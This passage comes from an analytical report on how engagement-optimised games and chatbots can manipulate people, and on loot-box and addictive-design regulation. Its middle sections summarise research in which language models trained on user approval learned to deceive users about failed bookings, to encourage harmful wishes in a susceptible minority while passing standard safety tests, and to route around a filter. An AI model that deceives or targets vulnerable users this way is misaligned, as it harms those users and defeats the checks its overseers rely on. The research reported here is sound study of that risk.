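Engagement training is still a plausible cause of these replies, since they do increase engagement and companies have an incentive to reward them. The evidence from the app audit is mixed. Flourish had a different purpose and produced no manipulative replies, but Chai, whose researchers had published a method for rewarding longer chats, produced them at the lowest rate of the other five apps. Chai may have changed its method since 2023. A proper test would compare one model's replies to the same goodbyes, playing the same characters, before and after engagement training. Experiments with simulated users come closer to this than either study does.

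Long use can also mean a character is meeting a real need. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who used general chatbots for emotional support. Many couldn't afford therapy or didn't want to burden their friends, and they valued having somewhere to talk at any hour. Some also said they had become dependent. Vecchione and colleagues argue that constant validation and weak ways of disengaging deepen this dependence.

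### Generative characters in released games

Game studios have begun to release characters that run on language models. *AI NPCs in Games*, a marketing page from the maker of the game *Wanderfolk*, lists several. *inZOI*, released in March 2025, has 300 computer-controlled characters that use a small language model on the player's device. *Naraka: Bladepoint* introduced AI teammates the same month. In *Suck Up!*, released in October 2025, players talk aloud to characters that use an OpenAI model. *Status*, in public beta since February 2025, simulates a social network with AI fans. The page gives May 2026 as the launch date for *Wanderfolk* and describes characters that use xAI's model Grok, remember the player, and gossip.

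The list identifies the technology behind each game but not the rewards used in training, so it doesn't show whether any of these characters learned from engagement data. The commercial motive is easier to document. Naavik's *AI NPCs*, an industry analysis, calls the potential retention benefits clear and suggests that AI shopkeepers could increase purchases by recommending items suited to the player. It also points out that studios have to weigh these benefits against computing costs. If a studio pays for every reply, it may lose money on a player who chats all night without buying anything. Running the model on the player's own device largely removes this financial reason to limit conversation.

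A studio that rents a general model from another company may have no control over how that company trained it, but the studio can still optimize a character by rewriting its instructions. Suppose it tests ten descriptions of a shopkeeper and keeps the one that brings the most players back the next day. That description might make him funnier, or make him end every conversation by hinting at a secret he will reveal tomorrow. The studio would have to read the chats to find out which.

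## When maximizing engagement produces manipulation

A studio that tests ten descriptions of a shopkeeper and keeps the one with the best return rate may end up with a manipulative character that nobody set out to write. The same can happen with any system trained on engagement if four conditions hold:

1. The reward depends on what a person does.
2. The system's actions can change what she does.
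3. Some changes that harm her raise the reward by more than the harmless alternatives would.
4. Training finds those changes.

If all four hold, the system will learn to harm some people, often by manipulating them. Players can leave a free game at any time, so treatment they recognize as bad for them and can easily resist will usually lower engagement. The harmful treatment that raises engagement will mostly go unnoticed by players or exploit a weakness, which are the usual marks of manipulation.

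Each condition can fail. The first fails if no player affects the reward, as with a level generator rewarded for levels that a test program can finish. The second fails if the system controls too little. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system probably has no incentive to change people when that is impossible or very difficult, but often has one when it is easy. The third fails if harmed players leave quickly or if something harmless works better. If new levels had raised retention by four points in the ten-version test, the studio would have chosen them over cancelled progress. The fourth fails if the system never tries the harmful action, has too little data to detect its effect, or can't identify which players the action works on.

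An engagement reward meets the first condition by definition, and the experiments with difficulty, reminders and chatbots show that software can meet the second. The third and fourth are harder to establish.

### Changing what a player wants

A system that plans further ahead can increase engagement by changing what a player wants as well as by responding to it. Suppose a game shows a player either an ordinary event or a collecting event each day. The collecting event bores her slightly, so she plays five minutes less that day. But it leaves her wanting to complete the set, so she plays ten minutes more the next day.

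| Minutes played today | Ordinary event today | Collecting event today |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary event yesterday | 30 | 25 |
| Collecting event yesterday | 40 | 35 |

The ordinary event always yields five more minutes of play today than the collecting event, whatever happened yesterday. A system with a discount factor γ of 0 always picks the ordinary event, and the player plays 30 minutes a day. The collecting event adds ten minutes tomorrow, which count as 10γ minutes after discounting, so a system with γ above 0.5 picks it every day, and she settles at 35 minutes. The player and the reward are the same in both cases, but the second system has given her a desire she didn't have before.

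A studio could try to prevent this by setting γ to 0. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested that idea in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. The table is a rescaled version of one they used. They call an incentive hidden if it exists but the training method doesn't lead the system to act on it. With γ at 0, the incentive to invest in tomorrow's play should stay hidden, and with a basic learning algorithm it almost always did.

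The researchers then trained many learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. When there were many learners, they often came to choose the equivalent of the collecting event. Each learner still adjusted its choices only to the current reward. But one that happened to choose collecting events had 35-minute days, while the others had 30-minute days, so it was more likely to be copied. A studio does much the same thing when it runs several short-sighted systems side by side and keeps the one with the best weekly figures.

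Another algorithm, a learner with γ set to 0, failed without any such selection. In three of five runs, it kept choosing the investment 80–90% of the time. It tended to repeat its last action, so it mostly compared collecting events that followed other collecting events (35 minutes) with ordinary events that followed other ordinary events (30 minutes). A short horizon therefore does not reliably prevent this behavior.

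*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) offers a way to identify this behaviour. It defines a system as exploiting user tampering if the same training would have taught it to act differently in a world where its recommendations couldn't change people's preferences. The far-sighted system in the example meets this definition because it would choose ordinary events if the collecting events didn't make the player want to complete the set.

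They also simulated a system that recommended 30 political articles in a row and earned a reward for each click. One of the five simulated readers initially clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of centrist or right-wing ones. Showing partisan readers articles from the other side made them more likely to click on articles from their own, up to a limit of 75%. The system spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence learning each reader's views. In the second quarter, it mostly showed partisan readers articles they disliked, and in the second half it showed them articles they agreed with. It gave the centrist reader centrist articles because it had no way to polarize that reader.

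Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarization effect into the simulation, so their result doesn't show how strongly real readers would react. A simple policy that recommended articles at random for the first third of the sequence, then kept recommending the most successful source, got about as many clicks as the trained system. A company might therefore lose little by avoiding tampering, but the system still learned to tamper each time the researchers repeated the experiment.

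### Approval from simulated users

Language models can learn harmful behaviour without planning far ahead. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already undergone safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model to imitate conversations with high ratings and avoid those with low ratings, and repeated the cycle several times.

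They used four settings, with about 128,000 opening situations in total.

| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Supporting a user's harmful wish, such as taking drugs or stealing | To encourage the wish and leave out its consequences |
| Booking assistant | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To claim success or talk the user out of the trip |
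| Advice on a risky choice | A user who made the harmful choice, enjoyed it and rated later replies more highly | To omit the drawbacks so that more users made that choice |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model behaved well in most of these situations, but harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. The same happened with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the Llama model.

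In the first version of the therapy setting, every simulated user approved of harmful encouragement, which is unrealistic. The researchers therefore made only some users susceptible and gave them background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else suitable advice. It could do this without being told that these users were gullible, as long as something in their descriptions set them apart.

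Such targeting is hard to detect. If an auditor read the conversations of 50 randomly chosen users, there would be a 36% chance that none of them was in the susceptible 2%. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity don't solve this problem. When Williams and colleagues ran such tests on their trained models, the scores often barely differed from those before training, even when the model had learned to encourage harm in every user. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores didn't change at all. Nothing in the tests indicated that the model was talking to a susceptible person, so they didn't trigger the harmful behavior.

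The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to mix standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell only a little. But the model's scores on the standard tests improved, so a company relying on those tests would have thought the model had become safer.

The second remedy was to have another language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced harm, but none of the four versions of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from learning to lie about successful bookings. The model instead learned to discourage users from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Training favoured these questions because the filter could recognize them less easily than lies.

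Williams and colleagues also had the trained model write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning usually justified harmful replies as good for the user, and quite often it justified deceiving users for their supposed benefit. The researchers acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it chooses its replies, so although this reasoning suggests intent, it may not be reliable evidence of it.

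This was an early demonstration with models that are small by current standards. The researchers decided which users would approve of harm, so the third condition was built into the experiment, which tested the fourth. The experiment gives good evidence that ordinary training can lead a model to identify a small susceptible group and treat it differently from everyone else. It provides little evidence about how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs.

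### Competing for an audience

In a later experiment, *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who read two messages at a time and picked the one they preferred. The researchers trained the models on the winning messages, and in one version also taught them to predict the audience's comments.

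The larger model GPT-4o then compared each message with its source and looked for false or harmful content. The researchers checked 100 of its judgements by hand and mostly agreed with them. The table shows the results for the version that used the audience's comments. The win rate is the share of contests that the trained model won against the same model before training.

| Task and model | Win rate | Problem counted | Before training | After training |
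|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Both models also produced more populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and more encouragement of harmful behaviour in the posts. All this happened even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

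The study's headline figures sound more dramatic. They include a 188.6% rise in disinformation with a 7.5% gain in engagement (the fifth row of the table). The study also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14.0% rise is about three more misleading pitches per thousand, which is less than the typical variation between GPT-4o's repeated assessments of the untrained model. Some of the errors were also minor. In one post counted as disinformation, the trained model gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, when the article reported at least 78.

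When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, income and similar facts, misrepresentation and populist rhetoric rose again. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

The results suggest that the third condition can hold without anyone arranging it, since an audience sometimes rewarded falsehoods without being told to. But the effect was small and inconsistent, and it reversed in one of the six rows. The study also measured engagement by which post a simulated reader preferred, not by time spent or return visits.

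### Are real people harder to fool?

Simulated users may be easier to fool than real ones, who have other sources of information and can learn from experience. El and Zou partly tested this objection by asking people which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained Llama model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost exactly the simulated win rate. The simulation therefore predicted which pitches would appeal to people, but El and Zou didn't test whether the false claims in particular attracted them. They accept that real users might penalize fabrications they can check.

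Companies may also train systems on simulated users. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a simulator that predicts how someone with a given history will respond to the next item. The researchers built it from logs of 2.5 million users of a Chinese-language platform and use its predictions as a source of rewards. A system trained this way could learn tricks that work only on the simulator. A live A/B test would probably eliminate those, but it would keep the tricks that also work on people.

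The best evidence from real users comes from Meta's AI assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained it partly on a prediction of whether users would respond to a message with a heart, which they do for about one message in a thousand. They compared two versions of this assistant with one trained only for helpfulness and safety, and each of the three answered at least a million prompts.

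| | No weight on hearts | Low weight | High weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The assistant became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. So the assistant also learned to say goodbye for no reason, and one trained version answered a user's greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat.

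This confirms that training on real users' approval can teach a model to exploit quirks in how people give it. But an unnecessary goodbye is a nuisance and hardly manipulation. Han and colleagues didn't look for a susceptible minority, so their results neither confirm nor rule out the targeting that Williams and colleagues found. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and others that found something closer to deception, which is that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead real evaluators about whether the models' answers to factual and programming questions are correct.

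### Approval and playing time

Williams and colleagues rewarded approval, whereas games usually reward time, return visits or spending. Meta's experiment shows how much this difference matters. Han and colleagues chose to train on hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active the following week. Yet both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original and tended to close the conversation. A system rewarded for conversation length would have learned to prolong conversations, and might have produced something like the "one more thing" reply that kept people chatting after they had said goodbye.

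We therefore can't assume that a game character trained on playing time would behave like Williams and colleagues' chatbot. The four conditions can still hold for playing time, but the harmful behaviour would be whatever keeps people playing. Chat logs contain some clues about what that might be.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm while using chatbots. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average as it did after other messages. After the chatbot presented itself as sentient, it lasted more than 50% longer. When users expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became much more likely to do the same within the next three messages.

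If such messages cause people to keep chatting, training on conversation length would make them more common. We can't tell from the logs whether they do, because someone who is already absorbed in a conversation may both stay longer and say more romantic things. The researchers also chose these 19 people because they had come to harm, so the results don't show how ordinary users respond. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, which, as far as OpenAI has said, was not trained to maximize conversation length.

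### Does manipulation require long-term planning?

Most of these language models learned from single replies or very short conversations, but they could still learn to manipulate users because some harmful replies are rewarded immediately. A chatbot that encourages a susceptible user to take drugs gets the user's approval in the same conversation, so it doesn't need to plan beyond it.

The evidence that training can lead AI systems to gradually change what people want still comes mainly from small simulations, such as those of Krueger and colleagues and of Kasirzadeh and Evans. Williams and colleagues also tried training over up to ten steps, but the training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly. This could change with better methods for training over long conversations, or if developers repeatedly keep the version with the best weekly or monthly figures.

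### Would competition punish harmful games?

A studio could plausibly argue that competition will keep the third condition from holding when the harm is quick and easy to trace to the game, because players will abandon a game that treats them badly. The pleading replies to a goodbye, for example, made people want to quit. The argument is less plausible when the harm is slow, because someone who has slept badly for a month may blame herself instead of the game.

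Targeting also weakens this check. Suppose 10,000 players each play for one hour a week, and a system finds a way to get the most susceptible 2% to play for three. Those 200 players now play for 600 hours in total instead of 200, so two-thirds of them could quit in distress before the total fell back to where it started. Bad publicity might be a stronger deterrent. If all 200 stayed but more than 400 other players quit after hearing about the practice, the studio would lose hours overall. But someone would first have to discover the practice, which is difficult when the system treats 98% of players well.

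Competition can make matters worse. If buyers can't check a product's description, a seller who exaggerates takes customers from one who doesn't, which gives the honest seller a reason to exaggerate too. El and Zou call this a race to the bottom. Their experiment supports it only weakly, because misrepresentation increased so little. Players can also check a game by trying it for free, although they can't find out that way what the next six months of play will be like.

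### Which game systems meet the conditions?

Systems differ mainly in what they can do to a player and in whether anything selects for the harmful options.

| System | What it controls | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Character trained on engagement | Almost anything it could say, adapted to what the player has told it | All four can hold |
| Live operations system rewarded for return visits or spending | Offers, deadlines, streaks and reminders from a list | All four can hold if the list includes harmful options |
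| Matchmaking or difficulty system rewarded for continued play | Who wins, how often and how narrowly | All four can hold, but the range of harm is narrow |
| Hand-written rule that nobody tests or revises | One fixed response | The fourth fails |
| Churn or spending predictor on its own | Nothing | The second fails until something acts on its forecasts |
| Board game program rewarded for a close result | Its own moves | The reward depends on the player's moves, but she can't raise it by playing longer |

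The argument that maximizing engagement produces manipulation fits AI characters best, but only those that learn from engagement or whose makers select them for it. These characters can behave in harmful ways that nobody proposed, and players may tell them about their loneliness, their debts or their plans to quit.

A live operations system chooses from a list of options that staff give it, so it can learn which players respond to an existing penalty for missing a day, but it can't invent a new one. If the list contains only new levels and small gifts, the worst the system can do is choose badly among them. The fifty-week example of weekly tests shows how such a list can fill up with harsher options, so someone has to check both what staff add and what the system picks.

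Matchmaking and difficulty systems can secretly arrange a losing streak or hold a player back on a level. This harms players, especially weak ones, but the systems have few ways to change what someone wants from the game. They become more dangerous when a studio connects them to other systems. Suppose one team trains the matchmaking system to maximize total revenue and another trains the shop to do the same. If the shop learns to make its offers after losses, the matchmaking system could learn to supply losses to the players who respond to those offers. Each team could miss this pattern if it inspected only its own system.

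## Limits from developers' ethical debates and from law

Someone has to decide what counts as mistreating players before a studio can stop a system from doing it. Game developers were arguing about this long before language models, and regulators in the United States, China and the European Union have set or proposed limits. Nearly all of these arguments and rules were meant for human designers, but many apply equally to designs that a learning system chooses.

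### Rewards in place of good play

In talks he gave in 2007, Jonathan Blow, the designer of the puzzle game *Braid*, attacked the common practice of scheduling rewards so that players don't get bored and leave. His main example was *World of Warcraft*, an online role-playing game in which people fight monsters to gain levels and equipment. Blow called the practice exploitation, because a steady supply of small rewards can keep people playing through stretches they would otherwise find dull. He compared some rewards to food and others to drugs, and asked whether people would still play a game if its designers removed the scheduled rewards.

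A studio could run Blow's test as an experiment. Suppose 500 of 1,000 players return the next day when the game offers a daily prize, and 350 of another 1,000 return when it doesn't. A system trained to maximize return visits would be rewarded for the extra 150 players, but Blow would say the game itself wasn't good enough to bring them back.

The test works less well when the rewards are part of the play. Someone who enjoys building up a character over several months would lose interest if the levels disappeared, but this doesn't show that anyone exploited her. The test works better for rewards unrelated to what a player does in the game, such as a prize for opening the app. In the *PowerWash Simulator* data, more satisfying sessions were barely longer. This fits Blow's suspicion that something other than good play keeps people going, though the cause need not be a reward schedule.

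### "Let's go whaling"

Torulf Jernström, who ran the Finnish mobile studio Tribeflame, gave a talk at an industry conference in Helsinki in 2016 on techniques for getting players to spend more, particularly the biggest spenders. He recommended a very cheap first purchase, for example, because someone who has paid once is more likely to pay again, and in-game currencies, because they make it harder to keep track of real money. He warned the audience that some of the tricks might shock them, and said he would leave morality out of the talk. A recording later spread well beyond the conference, and many players took it as proof of what the industry thought of them.

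The talk listed what works and left the morality for later, and people tend to use such a list as it stands. In the talk's defense, the sales methods it described were familiar. Supermarkets also use cheap first offers and deadlines, and a designer who wants to avoid a technique has to know about it.

A studio likewise separates what works from what is right when it rewards a system for revenue alone. The system learns what raises revenue, and any moral judgement has to come from the people who choose its options, its reward or its limits. The system's methods are harder for people to challenge than Jernström's, because he described his aloud. A trained policy comes with no list of its techniques, and the studio may not know which ones raise revenue.

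### A code of ethics without a moral panic

Celia Hodent, a neuroscientist and consultant on how players experience games, leads an effort to get the game industry to adopt a code of ethics (Takahashi, 2026). She thinks the industry should address warranted concerns about addiction while avoiding a moral panic about games.

The evidence gives her some support on both points. Playing time doesn't seem to harm the typical adult, so a code that treated long hours as harmful in themselves would target the wrong thing. But the association between loot boxes and problem gambling warrants concern.

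Competition may make an ethical code harder to follow. Takahashi cites an industry presentation by the analyst Matthew Ball showing that games are losing ground to short videos, social media, AI companions, sports betting and online gambling. Takahashi worries that companies could respond by making their games more addictive.

Suppose two studios each have 100,000 daily players. If one starts cancelling players' progress when they miss a day, it rises to 110,000 and the other falls to 85,000. If both do it, players tire of the whole genre and each studio has 95,000. Each studio gains by using the harsher rule whatever the other does, but if both use it, both end up with fewer players than they started with. A code of conduct could prevent this, but only if each studio can check that the other is following it and breaking it carries a penalty. A code changes very little if the only studios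 that sign it would have behaved well anyway, and a code for game developers does not bind betting apps.

The Scottish Games Network's *The EU Digital Fairness Act* (2026) gives the industry a selfish reason to define ethical design. It argues that a handful of aggressive operators have relied on artificial friction and psychological triggers, and that the resulting rules will also affect honest studios unless there is a clear way to tell ethical design from the rest.

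### Would players approve, and can they stop?

A code needs tests that designers can apply in their daily work. One is Blow's question about removing the rewards. Another is whether players would approve of a practice if someone explained it to them. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein argue for a similar principle, taken from the philosopher John Rawls, that an institution shouldn't adopt a policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend in public. A third test is whether a player can stop, for an evening or for good, without losing something she has already earned or paid for.

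Here is how I would expect these last two tests to come out for some of the practices already described.

| Practice | Would players approve if told? | Can they stop without loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Daily prize that waits for the player | Probably, since the game advertises it | Yes |
| Event that cancels all progress after a missed day | They already know the rule, and many dislike it | No |
| Secretly easier boards for players about to quit | Many would, but not those who want to test their skill | Yes |
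| Opponents chosen so that a weak player loses | The weak player wouldn't | Yes |
| Character that hints at "one more thing" after a goodbye | Probably not, since people rated such replies as manipulative | Yes, apart from unsatisfied curiosity |

A practice can pass one test and fail the other. Announcing the event rule more clearly would not help a player who is about to lose three weeks of progress. The weak player is free to quit at any time, but she doesn't know that the system has selected her to lose.

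The approval test also depends on which players the studio asks. If a system treats 98% of players well and exploits the other 2%, most players surveyed will probably approve of it, so the studio has to find out what the system does to the players it treats worst and ask them. A studio that tests ten versions and keeps the winner without knowing why it won can't explain the system to anyone.

### What studios have tried

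Published odds are the most common voluntary limit on loot boxes. Apple has required games in its App Store to publish them since December 2017. Many games also guarantee a rare item after a set number of draws without one. In *Genshin Impact*, a role-playing game from the Chinese company HoYoverse, each draw has had a 0.6% chance of producing a top-rarity item, and a player who gets none in 89 draws always gets one on the 90th.

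A guarantee helps unlucky buyers most. Suppose a box costs $2 and has a 1% chance of containing the item a player wants. Without a guarantee, she needs 100 boxes on average, which cost $200, and one player in 20 will still not have the item after spending $596 on 298 boxes. If the 100th box always contains the item, nobody pays more than $200 and the average cost falls to about $127.

But the guarantee also gives her a reason not to stop. After 80 failures, a player without a guarantee would still have to pay $200 on average, so her past purchases give her no reason to continue. With the guarantee, she can expect to pay about $36 more, which may well be worth it. If the count of failures expires at the end of the month, she loses $160 worth of progress by stopping. So the guarantee caps her spending but fails the test of stopping without loss, unless the count carries over.

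Spending caps are simpler. In 2012, the Japanese companies GREE and DeNA limited how much young users could spend each month on their mobile platforms. A cap for adults would cost companies more, because so much of their revenue comes from so few people. Suppose each ordinary payer spends $20 a month and each top spender $180, which fits the earlier estimate that the top tenth of payers bring in half of the revenue from purchases. A monthly cap of $100 would not affect the ordinary payers, but it would cut the company's sales by 22%. The main advantage of a cap is that the company doesn't have to tell contented collectors from problem gamblers, because the same limit applies to both.

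Some games reward players for resting. While testing *World of Warcraft*, its developer, Blizzard, reduced the experience points that people earned after playing for a long time. Testers hated this. Blizzard then presented nearly the same numbers as a bonus for players who had been away, and the complaints stopped. The bonus builds up for about ten days while a character is logged out in an inn, then stops growing. It helps players who take a day off fall less far behind, but it also gives them a reason to come back, and a studio could easily tune it for that purpose.

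Break reminders seem to do little on their own. The best evidence I know of comes from gambling. *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up in a real-world setting* (Auer and Griffiths, 2015) studied a message that appeared after 1,000 consecutive games on an online slot machine. A simple message led people to stop in 0.67% of these sessions. A longer one, which told them how unusual such long sessions were and added some advice, led them to stop in 1.39%. That is about twice as often, but players still carried on in more than 98% of sessions. People who have just played 1,000 games may be unusually hard to interrupt, so a reminder after an hour of a puzzle game might work better.

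### Do companies keep to their own limits?

*What are the odds?* (Xiao, Henderson and Newall, 2023) examined the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in the United Kingdom, where disclosure of loot box odds depended on Apple's rule and industry self-regulation. Of the games with loot boxes, 64% disclosed the odds. An earlier study of Chinese games, whose publishers were legally required to disclose the odds, found a rate of 95.6%. The two countries differ in other ways, but the large gap is consistent with companies taking legal duties more seriously.

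Warning labels did worse. Age-rating bodies promised to label games that sell random items, known as loot boxes, but *Beneath the label* (Xiao, 2023) found that 71 of 100 popular games with loot boxes in Google's app store had no such label.

Companies don't always comply with laws either. Belgium's gambling regulator decided in 2018 that paid loot boxes break the country's gambling law. In *Breaking Ban* (2023), Xiao found that 82 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium still made money from some kind of random purchase. The Chinese duty and the Belgian ban were both legally binding, so legal force can't explain the difference between them. Enforcement probably matters more, along with how much a company loses by complying. Publishing a table of odds costs much less than removing a main source of income.

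Even full compliance might not change much. In a survey of Chinese players by Xiao, Fraser and Newall, 84.6% of loot box buyers had seen published odds, but only 19.3% of those who had seen them, or about 16% of all buyers, said they spent less as a result. In Chen and colleagues' pricing model, the company can take nearly all the value of its items even though buyers know the exact odds. Published odds protect people from being misled about a gamble, but they do little for someone who knows the odds and can't stop.

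### Enforcement in the United States

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used general consumer law against game companies. In December 2022, it announced that Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, would pay $520 million to settle two cases. Of this, $275 million was a penalty under children's privacy law and $245 million was for refunds to players.

In the refund case, the FTC alleged that *Fortnite*'s confusing button layout led people to buy items by accident with a single press, in some cases while they were trying to wake the game from sleep mode. It also alleged that Epic used internal testing to make the cancel and refund options harder to find, and locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their card companies. Under the settlement, Epic may not charge players without their clear consent or lock them out for disputing a charge.

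The allegation about testing matters most for learning systems. A company that tests several positions for a refund button and keeps the one with the fewest refunds will put the button where it is hardest to find, even if nobody intended to hide it. The test results then become evidence that the company knew the effect of the placement.

In January 2025, the FTC announced a $20 million settlement with HoYoverse over *Genshin Impact*. The agency alleged that the company had misled children and other players about the odds of winning rare prizes and about what they cost, partly by making players exchange one virtual currency for another. The settlement bars the company from selling loot boxes to children under 16 without a parent's consent, and requires it to disclose odds and exchange rates and to let people buy loot boxes directly with real money. The game already had published odds and guaranteed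 items, but these voluntary limits did not resolve the FTC's concerns.

Refund buttons and exchange rates both concern money. American law treats a practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. An unwanted $20 charge easily fits this definition. Proving that a difficulty system caused substantial injury by keeping a player up until two in the morning would be much harder, especially since she could have put the phone down. A system rewarded for minutes played could therefore do a good deal of harm before the law treated it as unfair.

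### China's limits on playing time

China has directly limited how long people under 18 can play online games. From November 2019, the limit was 90 minutes on most days and three hours on public holidays. In 2021, the government tightened it to one hour in the evening, only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of the 2019 rules in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*. They used records of more than 7 billion hours of play from about 2.4 billion Chinese player profiles, and defined heavy play as more than four hours a day on at least six days a week. They found no fall in heavy play after the rules took effect, and an account was slightly more likely to be played heavily in any given week.

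The rules may still have changed how minors played. The data didn't record players' ages, so a fall among minors could have been hidden by the much larger number of adults. If minors made up 10% of heavy players and the rules halved their number, the total would fall by 5%, and a 6% rise among adults would hide it. The study also covers only games that used one company's data-collection software, and it doesn't cover the stricter rules of 2021. Still, the government presumably hoped for an effect large enough to see, and none appeared.

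Minors can also get around a time limit by borrowing an adult's account. The limit doesn't change the system's reward, either. A game that a child can play for only an hour still earns more if it makes her eager for the next hour.

### What the EU has proposed

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), whose rules deal with game design more directly. The act would replace a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, can still change the proposal, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the final text enters into force.

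Article 10 would ban companies from designing or running online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate people, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. Similar wording in an existing law covers only online platforms, but Article 10 would cover every trader with an online interface (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). An annex lists deceptive designs that would always be illegal, and the Commission could add to it. The ten listed designs include fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways to refuse, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision (Domínguez de Olazábal, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, 2026).

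Two features of this ban make it well suited to systems that learn. First, it applies to designs based on their likely effects, so a studio couldn't defend a manipulative event by showing that nobody meant it to manipulate. Second, as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, the draft counts continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". A design that tricks someone into another hour of play could therefore break the rules even if she buys nothing, the situation in which American law is weakest.

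It is less clear whether Article 10 would cover hidden difficulty adjustment or matchmaking. To apply it there, a regulator would have to treat the choice of a puzzle board or an opponent as part of how a company operates its interface. A character's reply to a goodbye looks like an easier case, because the player reads it on the screen while deciding whether to leave.

The next three articles deal with purchases in games.

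| | All players | Minors |
|---|---|---|
| Paid virtual currencies (Article 14) | The game shows what each item costs in real money | Off until a parent approves |
| Loot boxes and other paid random rewards (Article 15) | The game shows the odds and lets players switch the whole system off | No sales |
| Paying to win or to progress (Article 16) | Still allowed | No sales |

The rules for minors apply if a game is directed at them or if the company knows "with reasonable certainty" that a player is under 18. According to Mobilegamer.biz's *EU’s draft Digital Fairness Act takes aim at loot boxes* (2026), a leaked draft that closely resembled the published one counted minors as a significant part of the audience if they made up at least 25% of it.

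Article 16 would affect difficulty systems indirectly. Petrov (2026), in *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games*, reports that it covers paid ways past artificial difficulty walls. The $1 gates in the puzzle game that Ascarza and colleagues studied would probably count, and the extras that make a level easier might too. If the ban stops a company from selling a child help with a hard level, a system rewarded for her purchases would no longer be rewarded for making the level hard. A system rewarded for rounds played still would be, because she would still play extra rounds to get past it.

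Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act would require companies to let people switch off features that "encourage compulsive or excessive use", including engagement streaks, autoplay, endless scrolling and some interactions with AI. The Commission could add to this list. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the Act and the KIDS Act, a September proposal on children's safety online, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their binding provisions.

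The Commission could investigate the largest cross-border cases itself and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €60 million for a company with sales of €1 billion. In coordinated cases, national authorities could impose fines of at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. A studio that gave up the winning version in the ten-version test would have lost 1.8 percentage points of retention. A fine of this size could easily outweigh that loss if the studio thought it had a real chance of being caught.

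### The industry's objections

Video Games Europe and the European Games Developer Federation, two trade bodies, called the proposal "unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate". In a joint statement quoted in Mobilegamer.biz's *Unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate* (2026), they argued that it would leave players with fewer games and undermine protections that already work, such as age ratings, parental controls and spending tools.

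The trade bodies' best objection is to the draft's use of age ratings. Most European games have a PEGI rating, which gives the youngest age a game is suitable for. The draft would let authorities use this rating as evidence of whom a game targets, and the trade bodies read this as treating every game rated below 18 as directed at children. But a game suitable for a 12-year-old may have a mostly adult audience, as many puzzle games do.

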